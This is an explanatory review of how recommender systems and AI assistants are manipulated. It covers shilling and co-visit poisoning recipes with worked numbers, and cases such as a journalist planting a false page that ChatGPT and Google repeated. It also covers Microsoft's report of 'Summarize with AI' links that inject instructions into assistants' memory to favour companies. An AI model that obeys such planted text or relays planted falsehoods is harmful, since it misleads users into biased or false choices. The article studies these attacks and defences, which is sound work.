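# Adversarial manipulation of AI recommender systems and the evidence for defences against it

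## How does a recommender choose, and which of its inputs can outsiders change?

A recommender system is software that scores items for a user and shows the highest-scoring ones. The items may be products, videos, posts, songs, job adverts or news stories, and platforms need such software because their catalogues are too large for anyone to browse. Much of its input comes from outside the company that runs it. Customers rate and click, sellers write listings, and strangers publish web pages. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately changing those inputs so that the system shows something it otherwise would not. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces the subject to a 2002 discussion of attacks on collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on patterns in many users' ratings, clicks or purchases. Large language models have since widened the subject,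 because a recommender that reads text can be manipulated through that text.

### From data to screen

A platform first collects explicit data, such as star ratings, and implicit data, such as purchases, searches and viewing time. It also holds each item's title, description and pictures. According to Google's course material, the system then narrows the items down in stages. A fast model picks candidates, which at YouTube reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model scores those candidates and keeps about ten. A re-ranking step then applies further constraints, for instance by removing items the user has disliked or moving newer ones up.

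The "For You" feed of the social network X is a working example of the same plan. X published the feed's code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and X (2026) updated its description of the code in May. When a user opens the feed, the software fetches their recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. It gathers candidate posts from those accounts and, through a similarity search, from everyone else. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked authors and posts containing muted words. A model then predicts the probability of fifteen actions for each remaining post, including a like, a reply, a click, a block and a report. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −50 for a report, a post with probabilities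 of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.001 scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. The software lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts, takes the top ones, and runs a final check for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore.

The negative weights let users push unwanted material down. In principle, they also let a group of hostile accounts train the model to treat a rival's posts as worth reporting.

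### The score as an inner product

The similarity search at X compares a vector (a list of numbers) for the user with a vector for each post. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains the idea behind this comparison. Its model represents every user and every item as a vector in the same space, typically with 20 to 100 dimensions. It predicts a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors, which is calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

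In a two-dimensional example, the first dimension runs from drama (negative) to comedy (positive) and the second from quiet (negative) to action (positive). Ana likes comedy and mildly prefers quiet films, so her vector is (1.0, −0.5). Film A, a gentle comedy, is at (0.8, −0.6), and film B, a loud comedy, is at (0.9, 0.8).

- Film A: 1.0 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−0.6) = 1.1
- Film B: 1.0 × 0.9 + (−0.5) × 0.8 = 0.5

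Ana sees film A first. Suppose someone plants ratings which, after the next round of training, move film B to (1.2, −0.2) and change nothing else. Film B's score becomes 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 and it overtakes film A, although Ana has done nothing.

The fuller version of the model adds offsets to the inner product:

predicted rating = overall average + item offset + user offset + inner product

Koren and colleagues illustrate the offsets with the film *Titanic*. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical viewer, rates films 0.3 below average, the first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. A batch of fake high ratings can raise an item's offset, which lifts its predicted rating for everybody, or shift the item's vector towards a particular group's taste.

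The basic model has no safeguard against manipulated ratings. Training chooses vectors and offsets that keep the squared errors on the known ratings small, with a penalty on large values, and it gives every rating the same weight, whoever gave it. Koren and colleagues describe a variant that attaches a confidence to each rating, partly to deal with adversarial users who try to tilt the ratings. This variant assumes that the operator can tell which ratings to distrust.

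### Recommenders that read pictures and text

Collaborative filtering has little data on a new item that nobody has rated. Image-aware recommenders ease this problem by using a neural network to turn the product photo into numbers that form part of the item's vector. The score still comes from comparing the user with the item, but part of the item's vector now comes from a file that the seller uploaded.

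*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that recommenders use language models. Some platforms use them to turn descriptions into vectors for a conventional recommender. In an LLM-based recommender, the platform puts the user's history and the candidate items into a prompt, often as plain text, and the language model generates the ranking. The wording of the prompt and the order of the candidates can then each affect the ranking as much as purchase patterns do. Wang and colleagues report that language models tend to favour items near the start of the list. X's ranker uses the architecture of a language model but avoids this order bias, because X masks the candidates from one another so that a post's score does not depend on the other candidates.

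An AI assistant, a conversational system that searches, reads and recommends on a user's behalf, may have no fixed catalogue. When a user wants a good kettle, it can search the web, read several pages and base its answer on what they contain, perhaps along with notes from earlier conversations.

### Who can write what

| Input | Who writes it | Who can restrict or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and clicks | Any account holder, including one person with many accounts | The platform |
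| Listing text and images | The seller | The platform, which sets the format and can reject a listing |
| Reviews | Customers, or people posing as customers | The platform's moderators |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and visitors who post comments there | The site's owner; the assistant's operator, who chooses what it retrieves |
| Links that fill in a prompt | Whoever makes the link | The user, by not clicking; the assistant's operator |
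| Stored memories | The assistant, from conversations and from material it processes | The user, where the settings allow it; the operator |

Most outsiders who can change a recommender's inputs have legitimate access to them. *GuardAgent* (2026), a study of defences for LLM-based recommenders, points out that merchants usually maintain their own titles and descriptions through interfaces that the platform provides. A seller can therefore rewrite a listing to sway the ranking without breaking into the system. Outsiders normally cannot change the model's parameters, the platform's instructions to its language model or the final filters.

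The last two rows of the table are the newest. Most major assistants accept links that open a conversation with text already in the input field. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites that put such links behind buttons offering to summarize the page. The text requests a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the site as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this instruction, it treats it in later conversations as the user's own preference. Documents and emails can carry similar hidden instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in data as an instruction.

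### Timing, aim and knowledge

Attacks are usually divided by timing. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a survey, distinguishes attackers who modify training samples from attackers who modify test samples. For a recommender, a poisoning attack plants data that the system later learns from. The classic example is a shilling attack, which uses fake user profiles with chosen ratings or clicks. An evasion attack alters an input, such as a product photo, that an already trained system uses to make its choice. The same act can be both, since a rewritten title is evasion when the ranker reads it and poisoning once the platform trains its next model on it. Memory poisoning, which plants a false fact or instruction in what an assistant stores between conversations, fits neither definition neatly because the planted text persists but works without any model being retrained.

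Attackers usually want a target item to be recommended more often (promotion) or less often (demotion). Older papers call these push and nuke attacks. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) treats demotion as a special case of promotion, presumably because a list has limited room, so promoting enough other items pushes the target off it. Attackers can also try to make recommendations worse in general. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) attributes that aim to competitors of the platform and targeted attacks to individual vendors. Cheng and colleagues consider general sabotage rarer in practice because it demands more of the attacker.

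How much the attacker knows affects how far a laboratory result carries over to a live platform. An attacker with full knowledge (a "white-box" attack) has the algorithm, its parameters and the data, and can calculate which fake ratings would have the most effect. An attacker with partial knowledge has only some of this, such as the algorithm without its parameters or a share of the ratings, and typically trains a substitute model to practise on. An attacker limited to queries sees only what the system recommends. Papers use "black-box" loosely for the weaker positions, and the attacker seldom starts with nothing. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), the black-box attacker cannot see the model or the platform's prompt, but has part of the interaction data, a small number of fake accounts and a limited supply of queries. Access to interaction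 data is a plausible assumption when the data are public star ratings, but less so when they are click logs, which platforms keep private.

Publishing a recommender's code or weights may also affect how easily outsiders can manipulate it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* identifies gaming as a potential risk of an earlier release that included ranking weights. X's 2026 description gives the signs of the weights but not their sizes. However, the release includes a small trained model that anyone can run. Attackers might be able to practise on this model, though it is unclear how useful that would be. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, expresses doubt that publishing part of the code clarifies how the feed sets its priorities.

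### Measuring attacks and defences

The hit ratio is the share of eligible users whose recommendation list contains the target item. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) counts only users who have not yet interacted with the item as eligible. If a shop has 1,000 customers and 100 of them already own a certain kettle, 900 are eligible. If the kettle appears in 9 of their lists before an attack and 45 afterwards, the hit ratio rises from 1% to 5%, which a paper may report as a fivefold rise or as four percentage points. The hit ratio also depends on the length of the list, since a top-50 list has far more room for the target than a top-10 list.

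Prediction shift is the average change in the target's predicted score. If three users' predictions for the kettle go from 3.1, 3.4 and 2.8 stars to 3.6, 3.7 and 3.5, the changes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, so the prediction shift is 0.5. That shift may not change what anyone sees. If every list already holds ten kettles predicted above four stars, the hit ratio stays at zero.

For language models, researchers more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. If 60 of 200 altered listings rank first, the rate is 30%. Some of those 60 might have ranked first anyway, so the rate means little unless researchers also report how many of the listings rank first unaltered.

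Detectors need two numbers. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of honest inputs that it wrongly flags. Imagine 10,000 accounts, 100 of them fake. A detector that flags 80 of the fakes and 198 of the 9,900 honest accounts has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, which sounds respectable. Yet 198 of the 278 flagged accounts, about 71%, belong to honest people. (Papers on recommendation quality also report a "recall", meaning the share of a user's actual choices that the list contained. It has nothing to do with catching attackers.)

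Cheng and colleagues give a measure called rank improvement for defences that weaken an attack without identifying the attackers. It is the fraction of the attack's gain that the defence removes. If an attack raises the kettle's hit ratio from 1% to 5% and a defence lowers it to 2%, the defence has removed three of the four percentage points gained and scores 0.75.

### What counts as inappropriate output

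An output can be inappropriate because of the item itself, such as a scam, or violent or sexual material in a child's feed. In one of Microsoft's invented but plausible scenarios, a parent asks whether an online game suits an eight-year-old, and an assistant with a planted memory leaves out the unmoderated chat and the predatory charges. In another, a business owner asks about cryptocurrency and is told little about the risk.

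A recommendation can also be inappropriate solely because of the item's rank. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, a freelancer asks which invoicing tool others use, and the assistant repeatedly names a service whose maker planted the suggestion, over equally good or better ones. The service is harmless, so a final check for spam and gore, like the one at X, would not remove it. The fault can be seen only by comparing the output with the ranking that honest inputs would have produced. Hit ratio and prediction shift measure this kind of change, but not whether the promoted item is mediocre or dangerous.

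The comparison depends on some agreement about which inputs are honest, and there is none. Sellers have always written copy to sell, and website owners have long written for search engines. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), the writing of web content so that AI assistants cite or recommend it, covers clear product data as well as planted falsehoods. The cases that Microsoft labels poisoning all came from real companies, some of which used tools sold as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO is search engine optimisation). Microsoft uses the harsher term because the instruction is hidden and the user never knowingly agreed to it. That seems a fair test for a hidden command to an assistant's memory, but it is less useful for judging visible text. Wang and colleagues' list of textual attacks includes adding a line that calls a product the most popular choice among customers, which any shop might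 print and which may well be true. In 2009, Koren and colleagues cited both massive advertising and adversarial users as reasons to trust some ratings less.

The disagreement affects the measurements. If a filter flags a listing for calling its kettle a customer favourite, the flag counts as a detected attack under Wang and colleagues' classification, but a seller whose kettle does outsell the others would consider it a false positive.

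## What manipulation has been found on systems in use?

People who investigate a live platform seldom know what it would have shown if every input had been genuine. They usually find either a strange recommendation, without knowing who caused it, or a planted input, without knowing what effect it had. Five well-documented cases differ in how much investigators have established.

| Case | Input altered | Who altered it | Did the output change? |
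|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2002 | Probably the record of what shoppers viewed | Unknown | Yes, and Amazon removed the recommendation |
| Twitter, 2023 | Unfollows, mutes, blocks and reports | Coordinated accounts, unnamed | Reportedly, but nobody has published a measurement |
| YouTube, 2017 | Video titles and familiar characters | Obscure production companies and pranksters | Children saw the videos, but the effect of the disguise is unclear |
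| ChatGPT and Google, 2026 | A page on a personal website | A BBC journalist, as a test | Yes, within 24 hours |
| AI assistants with memory, 2026 | Stored memories, through links on websites | 31 companies | Unknown, because Microsoft counted attempts |

### Clicks, blocks and reports

In December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, a new book by the American television evangelist Pat Robertson, recommended a sex manual for gay men. The manual appeared under the heading "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items", a list that Amazon's software compiled from what visitors had looked at and bought. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, which summarises a report by the technology news site CNet, Amazon removed the link after learning of it.

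Amazon's spokeswoman told CNet that the company had investigated and that the results "were not that of hundreds of customers going to the same items". Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* concluded that someone had tampered with the recommendations. Van Roy and Yan also treat the case as manipulation of collaborative filtering. Manipulation is the most likely explanation. Fake co-visits, in which someone repeatedly views two items together so that the software links them, would produce this result. But Amazon did not name a culprit or a method, and its statement does not strictly rule out a few real shoppers whose visits happened to have a large effect on the recommendations.

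Links to the manual also appeared in a section of the same page where customers wrote suggestions directly, so whoever put them there did not have to fool any software. Visitors also read that "Customers who wear clothes also shop for" clean underwear and cheetah-print slippers, a line Christianity Today attributes to Amazon itself. Anyone collecting strange recommendations as evidence of attacks could easily have included it by mistake.

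Coordinated accounts can also push material down. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, concerns the recommendation algorithm of Twitter, now X. It describes attackers using many accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report a target account, which lowers the reputation score that Twitter's software gives it. The entry, published on 3 April 2023, states that people had already used the method in March and April.

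The version of *CVE-2023-29218* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds a severity rating and a history of changes. On 11 April, NVD rated the attack as easy to carry out remotely and its effect on "availability" as high. "Availability" normally refers to whether a service keeps working. On 2 June, MITRE marked the entry as disputed and added Twitter's reply that letting these actions affect the ranking is "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability".

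Twitter's reply makes the mechanism more credible by confirming that blocks and reports influence the ranking. The size of the effect is unknown. Neither version of the entry names an affected account or compares its reach before and after. Twitter's point about the design was also reasonable, because the software receives much the same signals when a thousand people independently block a spammer as when a thousand people agree in a chat group to block someone they dislike. To treat the two differently, Twitter would need evidence of coordination.

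### Videos that passed as children's programmes

In November 2017, parents and journalists drew attention to YouTube videos that put characters from children's television into violent or frightening scenes. GBH's *Is YouTube's Algorithm Endangering Kids?* (2017) describes obscure production companies that quickly made videos with well-known characters, packed the titles with keywords and earned money from the ads. Some of the disturbing videos reached YouTube Kids, an app for young children. Citing The New York Times, GBH describes a mother who found her three-year-old watching a video on the app in which characters from the cartoon *PAW Patrol* died.

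The writer and artist James Bridle (2017) describes in *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* how producers used video titles to get their videos recommended. When a type of video became popular, such as the unwrapping of toy eggs, they combined its name with brand names and nursery rhymes in a single title so that their videos would appear in search results, the sidebar of suggestions and the "up next" queue. Because that queue plays automatically, a small child could reach such a video without choosing it.

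Bridle searched for "finger family", a nursery rhyme, in a private browser window so that earlier searches should not affect the results. An odd video, apparently assembled by software, ranked high in them and came from a channel with only 170 subscribers. Bridle also searched for an episode in which the cartoon character Peppa Pig visits the dentist, and the first page of results included an imitation in which the dentist more or less tortures her.

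These searches show that imitations ranked well, but not that their titles were the reason. Bridle warns that bots made, watched and commented on many children's videos, and that real children replayed them repeatedly. Fake views, repeat viewing and keywords could each have raised a video's position. The makers' intentions also varied. Many of the violent Peppa Pig videos were obvious parodies, and a parody made for adults is not an attack on a recommender, even if it frightens children. Bridle could not tell whether some other videos came from pranksters or from software recombining popular themes.

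In *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, published on 22 November, YouTube (2017) acknowledged "a growing trend" of videos falsely presented as family-friendly. It reported that it had closed more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos, and that it had withdrawn advertising from 3.5 million videos since June. It was also introducing age restrictions for videos that combined family characters with mature themes, and using machine learning to find suspect videos for human reviewers.

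None of those figures is a count of disguised videos. The closures and removals came under rules on content that features minors and may endanger a child, and the advertising rule covered family characters behaving violently or offensively, even in comedy or satire. Bridle also rejects YouTube's assurance that disturbing results on YouTube Kids were extremely rare, citing the growing number of complaints from parents. But complaints don't show how rare such results were, because even a tiny failure rate could upset many families on a site that, according to GBH, received 400 hours of new video every minute. Only YouTube had the viewing records needed to calculate that rate.

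Search suggestions may also have been open to manipulation. Later that month, YouTube's search box suggested a phrase about sex with children. GBH reports BuzzFeed's theory that trolls could have searched for the phrase often enough to make it look popular. The suggestion disappeared the same day. Google, which owns YouTube, told BuzzFeed that it was investigating, but did not respond when GBH's source, the American broadcaster NPR, asked for an explanation.

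### A test with an invented contest

The BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain avoided much of this uncertainty in 2026 by planting the false information himself. A search specialist had told him that people were manipulating AI assistants just by publishing articles on their own websites. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes how he checked this. He wrote a page on his little-visited personal site that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. The page cited a South Dakota contest that had never taken place and ranked Germain first, ahead of real colleagues who had agreed to appear and people he had made up.

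Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking when asked about the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above its search results copied the page almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, and Gizmodo suggests it was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page.

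Gizmodo blames companies for feeding unvetted web pages into their models. If this means retraining, a day was probably too short. The assistants more likely found the page through a web search and based their answers on it, which would make the test closer to an evasion attack than to a poisoning attack.

Germain knew what he had planted, and the contest appeared nowhere else, so the answers almost certainly came from his page. However, he had chosen an easy target. Gizmodo notes that almost nobody searches for the topic, so one page can dominate it. A false claim about the best mortgage would have to compete with many other pages.

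Germain published a second page, about traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the topic during their conversation, Google's AI Overview presented the invented officers as real. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take Germain's hot-dog title with a page claiming she had won a later contest, but an assistant still named him as champion. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, coverage that exposes a false claim can also make it harder to displace.

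Gizmodo later found that the answers had changed. Google's overview no longer named any journalist as a competitive hot-dog eater. ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions and, after more questions, attributed Germain's title to a single misleading or humorous source. Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had noticed the hoax, and both had told Germain they were working on the problem. But by then the web contained articles explaining the hoax, and the assistants' answers referred to them, so the new answers are weak evidence that either company had fixed the underlying weakness.

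Germain also found commercial examples. Gizmodo lists an AI answer that repeated a cannabis-sweet brand's false claim that its products had no side effects. Answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold retirement accounts came from press releases that promoted the firms. A false health claim or a recommendation of a scam shop can do harm whatever its origin. But manipulation is harder to show here than in the hot-dog test, because a press release can appear in an answer even if its author was not trying to influence an assistant.

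### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies were trying to plant instructions in AI assistants' memory through buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A stored instruction can affect many later answers, including answers to questions that involve no web page, whereas a misleading web page affects an answer only if the assistant retrieves it.

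Many assistants now save facts between conversations, such as a user's preferred writing style, details of a project or a standing request to cite sources, and the method relies on this feature. Each button is a link that fills in a prompt containing the company's request to be remembered. In the cases Microsoft describes, the assistant acts on the prompt automatically once the reader clicks, and it may save the request alongside the reader's real preferences. When the reader later asks about a related subject, the assistant can draw on the saved request and favour the company.

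Readers may have forgotten clicking a summary button by the time it affects what their assistant recommends. Microsoft illustrates this with an invented finance director who clicks such a button on a blog post, which plants a recommendation for one supplier of cloud computing. Weeks later, the director asks the assistant to compare suppliers. It strongly recommends that one, and the director's company commits millions to a contract. In another invented example, a user who asks for the day's news keeps receiving one outlet's version and believes it is a balanced selection.

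Microsoft demonstrated the first part of this process on a fictional website. Clicking the site's summary button led a popular assistant to list the site as a trusted source in its stored memories, which shows that the assistant could save a planted instruction. Microsoft does not report comparing the assistant's recommendations before and after, so it is unclear how strongly the instruction affected them.

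Microsoft checked whether companies were using the method by reviewing AI-related web addresses in 60 days of email traffic. It found 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" in the report's introduction) from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law and recipe websites. One of the companies sold security products. A separate prompt promoted a web address that was easy to confuse with that of a well-known site. Most of the examples Microsoft prints tell the assistant to remember a site as an authority or a source to cite, but the most aggressive were attempts to store entire advertisements, including product features.

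Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made code package and website plugins, which let a company add such buttons with little technical skill. Many of the sites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to treat a whole site as reliable may also give extra weight to what strangers post there, an effect the companies may not have intended.

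The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate or number of affected users. It says the effects varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. An attempt succeeds only if a reader clicks the link, the assistant saves the instruction, and the saved instruction changes a later answer. Microsoft offers its customers a search that identifies clicks on suspicious links, but it does not publish a count of them.

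The count of attempts may also be too low. The review covered links in emails, so it would have missed buttons on web pages whose links nobody had emailed. Microsoft reports that every prompt it found contained wording meant to make the instruction last, such as "remember". The searches it recommends to customers look for similar words. If its own researchers searched the same way, they would have missed prompts that did the same thing with different wording.

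Microsoft lists four safeguards in its own AI services:

- Prompt filtering detects and blocks known patterns of prompt injection.
- Content separation distinguishes the user's instructions from outside material.
- Memory controls let users see and delete what the assistant has saved.
- Continuous monitoring looks for new methods of attack.

The report contains no test results for any of them. Content separation seems better suited to instructions hidden in emails and documents than to these buttons. A summary button puts the company's words in the field where the user normally types, so the software must recognise that the user did not write them. Memory controls depend on people looking at the list, and Microsoft says that users who suspected a problem would not know how to check for it or fix it.

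It advises users to check where a link leads before clicking, treat links to AI assistants as cautiously as downloaded programs, and periodically review or clear the assistant's memory. It also suggests asking an assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. This might expose a planted instruction, but the explanation would come from an assistant with that instruction in its memory. Reading the stored memories is a more direct check.

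### What field evidence can establish

The Amazon pairing attracted attention because it was absurd, and Germain revealed his own deception. A seller trying to move a kettle from twelfth place to third wants to avoid attention. MPR News' *Some Amazon reviews are too good to be believed. They're paid for* (2018) reports that people who write reviews for money wait before posting, because a review that appears too soon after delivery looks suspicious. Known cases are therefore likely to overrepresent pranks, public tests and careless work.

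A documented case can prove that a kind of manipulation is possible, and a count such as Microsoft's gives a minimum number of attempts. Neither shows what share of recommendations are manipulated or how often attempts succeed. A technique's popularity doesn't show that it succeeds either, because a company can install a free plugin without checking whether it works. A shortage of confirmed successes is also weak evidence that systems are safe, because the attacks that succeed may be the ones that nobody detects.

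Deliberate tests on live systems give clearer evidence of cause and effect. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) cites earlier experiments that succeeded against YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp. But responsible testers must limit possible harm, which can lead them to choose unusually easy targets. Germain decided against declaring himself the best technology reporter because he thought that might be unethical, so he chose hot dogs, a subject on which his page had almost no competition.

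Platforms could learn much more from their own records by removing the suspicious accounts from a copy of their data, running the ranking again and comparing the two lists. The information they publish is usually less informative. In December 2017, YouTube promised a regular report with totals for the flags it received and the videos and comments it removed. Such totals show how much material a platform caught, but not how much it missed or how often it had already recommended the material it caught.

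## How do fake users and ratings move a recommendation?

Collaborative filtering treats each account as evidence of somebody's taste, so a person who controls many accounts can fake that evidence. In a shilling attack, the attacker gives every fake profile a chosen rating for the target item, usually the highest or lowest the site allows, and rates filler items to make the profile resemble a real customer's. Some attackers also rate a few selected items that tie the account to a particular audience, and the rest of the catalogue stays unrated.

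Filler items help a fake account avoid suspicion. In some recommenders they also determine which customers the account can influence.

### Three fake neighbours

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, describe recommenders that find the users most similar to a customer and combine their ratings. A common version starts from the customer's own average rating and adjusts it by what these "neighbours" thought of the item. Each neighbour contributes a deviation, meaning their rating of the item minus their own average, and closer neighbours count for more:

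predicted rating = customer's average + (sum of similarity × deviation) ÷ (sum of similarities)

Suppose Ben gives 3.5 stars on average. Three genuine neighbours, whose similarities to Ben are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, have rated a kettle with deviations of −1, −1 and 0. The seller then creates three fake accounts, each with a similarity to Ben of 0.7 and a deviation of +1.5.

- Before the attack: 3.5 + (−0.6 − 0.5 + 0) ÷ 1.5 = 2.77
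- After the attack: 3.5 + (−1.1 + 3.15) ÷ 3.6 = 4.07

The kettle's predicted rating rises from well below Ben's average to well above it, although neither Ben nor his real neighbours have changed their minds. The first fake account has the largest effect, raising the prediction to 3.48. The second raises it to 3.84 and the third to 4.07. More accounts would push it towards 5.0 in ever smaller steps. If the recommender used only the three closest neighbours, the three fakes would displace all the genuine ones and the prediction would be 5.0.

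The result depends heavily on the filler ratings. If the fake accounts had agreed with Ben on little else, with a similarity of only 0.1, the same five-star ratings would have raised the prediction to just 3.14. The fillers also set each fake account's average. An account that gives everything five stars has a deviation of zero from its average, so it can pull the prediction back towards Ben's average but not above it.

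### What the attacker has to know

Classic shilling attacks differ in how the fake profiles rate items other than the target, which determines what the attacker must find out first.

| Form | Ratings other than the target's | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random ratings for randomly chosen items | Roughly how ratings are spread across the site |
| Average | Each filler item's own average rating | The average of every filler item |
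| Bandwagon | Random ratings, plus top ratings for a few very popular items | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top ratings for items a chosen group likes, low ratings for the fillers | Which items that group likes |

A filler rated at its own average agrees with many real customers, which makes the average form more convincing than the random one. The bandwagon form relies on a few items attracting most of the ratings, so an account that likes several bestsellers shares some tastes with many people. In a segment attack, someone promoting an obscure horror novel would give top marks to famous horror novels and low marks to other items. The fake accounts then resemble horror readers, who are the people most likely to buy the book. To demote an item, attackers can use variants such as the "love/hate" profile, which gives the target the lowest rating and the fillers high ones.

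Researchers disagree about how much information these attacks require. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* lists the random and average forms as needing only minimal understanding of the rating data. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* lists the random and bandwagon forms as needing every rating on the site. The second view is probably because researchers calculate averages and popularity from a complete dataset when they compare attacks. An attacker could instead estimate both from the star averages and bestseller lists that many shops publish.

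Simple random and bandwagon profiles work mainly against recommenders that compare users, as in Ben's case. A recommender that compares items checks whether the same people liked both the kettle and the toaster, and randomly chosen fillers do little to create such a link. Segment profiles work better against this kind of recommender because the same fake users rate both the target and a set of well-known items highly.

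### Letting an algorithm choose the fake data

Hand-designed profiles follow a fixed recipe, and defenders can learn to recognise it. Researchers have therefore turned the choice of fake data into an optimisation problem with two levels, one nested inside the other:

- Outer level: choose fake data F, within a budget of accounts and ratings, to make the target's hit ratio under the model M(F) as high as possible.
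- Inner level: M(F) is the model that results from training on the real data and F together.

Fake ratings have no effect until the platform retrains its model, and retraining changes every user's and item's vector at the same time. An attacker who tunes the ratings against the current model may therefore find that the retrained model responds differently.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a shop of realistic size. With 900 items, there are about 9 × 10^16 ways to choose seven filler items for a single account, and testing each one properly would mean retraining the recommender. The hit ratio also doesn't give much guidance during the search, because it stays flat while the target rises from 300th place to 11th in a user's ranking, then jumps when the target enters the top ten. Attackers usually replace it with a smoother measure, such as the gap between the target's predicted score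 and the scores of the items already on each user's list.

Attackers also lack the platform's model, so they train a substitute, or surrogate. They use it to calculate gradients, which indicate how a small change to each fake rating would alter the target's score. They adjust the fake data in the most helpful direction, convert the result back into permissible ratings or clicks, retrain the surrogate and repeat. They hope that fake data that works on the surrogate will also work on the platform. This is plausible when both models learn from similar patterns of co-occurrence, and less so when the attackers' data come from another site or period.

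Influence functions let an attacker rank candidate fake ratings without training a new model for each. They use the shape of the training error around the finished model to estimate how its parameters would shift if one record counted slightly more. The estimate is most reliable for small changes, so it may become less accurate as the attack grows.

An attacker using reinforcement learning doesn't need a mathematical description of the model. A program chooses which items the fake accounts click, observes how often the target then appears, and repeats the choices that worked. But the program needs regular feedback from the recommender. The retrieval-augmented study calls this impractical for most real systems in its discussion of an earlier review-writing attack trained this way. Each round of trial clicks also gives the platform more behaviour to inspect.

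### Two earlier attacks

Many sites show a list of related items beside a product or video. They rank these items by their number of shared visits, sometimes after correcting for popularity. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, which Yang, Gong and Cai presented at the NDSS security conference in 2017, describes attacks on these lists that use fake co-visits to link a target item to a page with a large audience. Fake co-visits may also have caused Amazon's odd pairing in 2002.

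An invented example shows how few fake visits this can take. Suppose a popular toaster's page lists five related items, and the fifth has 30 shared visits with the toaster. A kettle with five shared visits needs 26 more to overtake it, if the other counts stay the same. If the site counts visitors who have not logged in, the kettle's seller can add these visits without any accounts. The lists are public, so the seller can see which items currently hold the places.

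This attack also has the best claim to have worked outside a laboratory. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2017 study with attacks on YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. It also cites *Take This Personally* (2013), whose attack exploited a flaw in how websites accept requests, making real people's browsers send fake clicks to YouTube, Google and Amazon. Nguyen and colleagues call that approach "profile pollution" because it corrupts a genuine user's history, and note that its dependence on such flaws limits its scale.

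*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) tested an optimised attack on neural-network recommenders, using two film-rating datasets and one music-listening dataset. On the largest, MovieLens-1M, adding fake accounts equal to 5% of the users gave randomly chosen target films a hit ratio of 0.0099, about 1.2 times the best result from earlier attacks. When the attacker knew only 30% of the ratings, the hit ratio was 0.0092.

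MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users, so the attack required about 300 fake accounts to place a film on roughly 60 people's lists, and some of those people might have seen it anyway. The 2021 study describes the threat as severe, but a film distributor seems to have little reason to mount an attack for so small a gain.

### Promoting an easier item first

Mao and colleagues aimed to reduce the number of fake accounts an attack needs. They say earlier attacks generally needed more than 1% of the user base to be fake, which is more than 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. Their method, IndirectAD, promotes the target item through a second item, the "trigger", which the recommender is already likely to show to the intended audience.

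An attacker might want crime readers to see an obscure cookery book. Promoting it to them directly is hard because their known tastes don't favour it. The attacker instead finds a crime novel that is easy to promote to them and creates fake accounts that have bought both books. Training on these purchases makes the system treat the two books as more similar, so it becomes more likely to recommend the cookery book to crime readers.

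To find the trigger, the attacker trains a surrogate model on part of the platform's data, tries promoting each candidate item for one round and keeps the one that responds best. A full search of 20,679 books took about three hours and 24 minutes. Checking only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect. An optimiser then adjusts the fake accounts' other purchases to promote both items.

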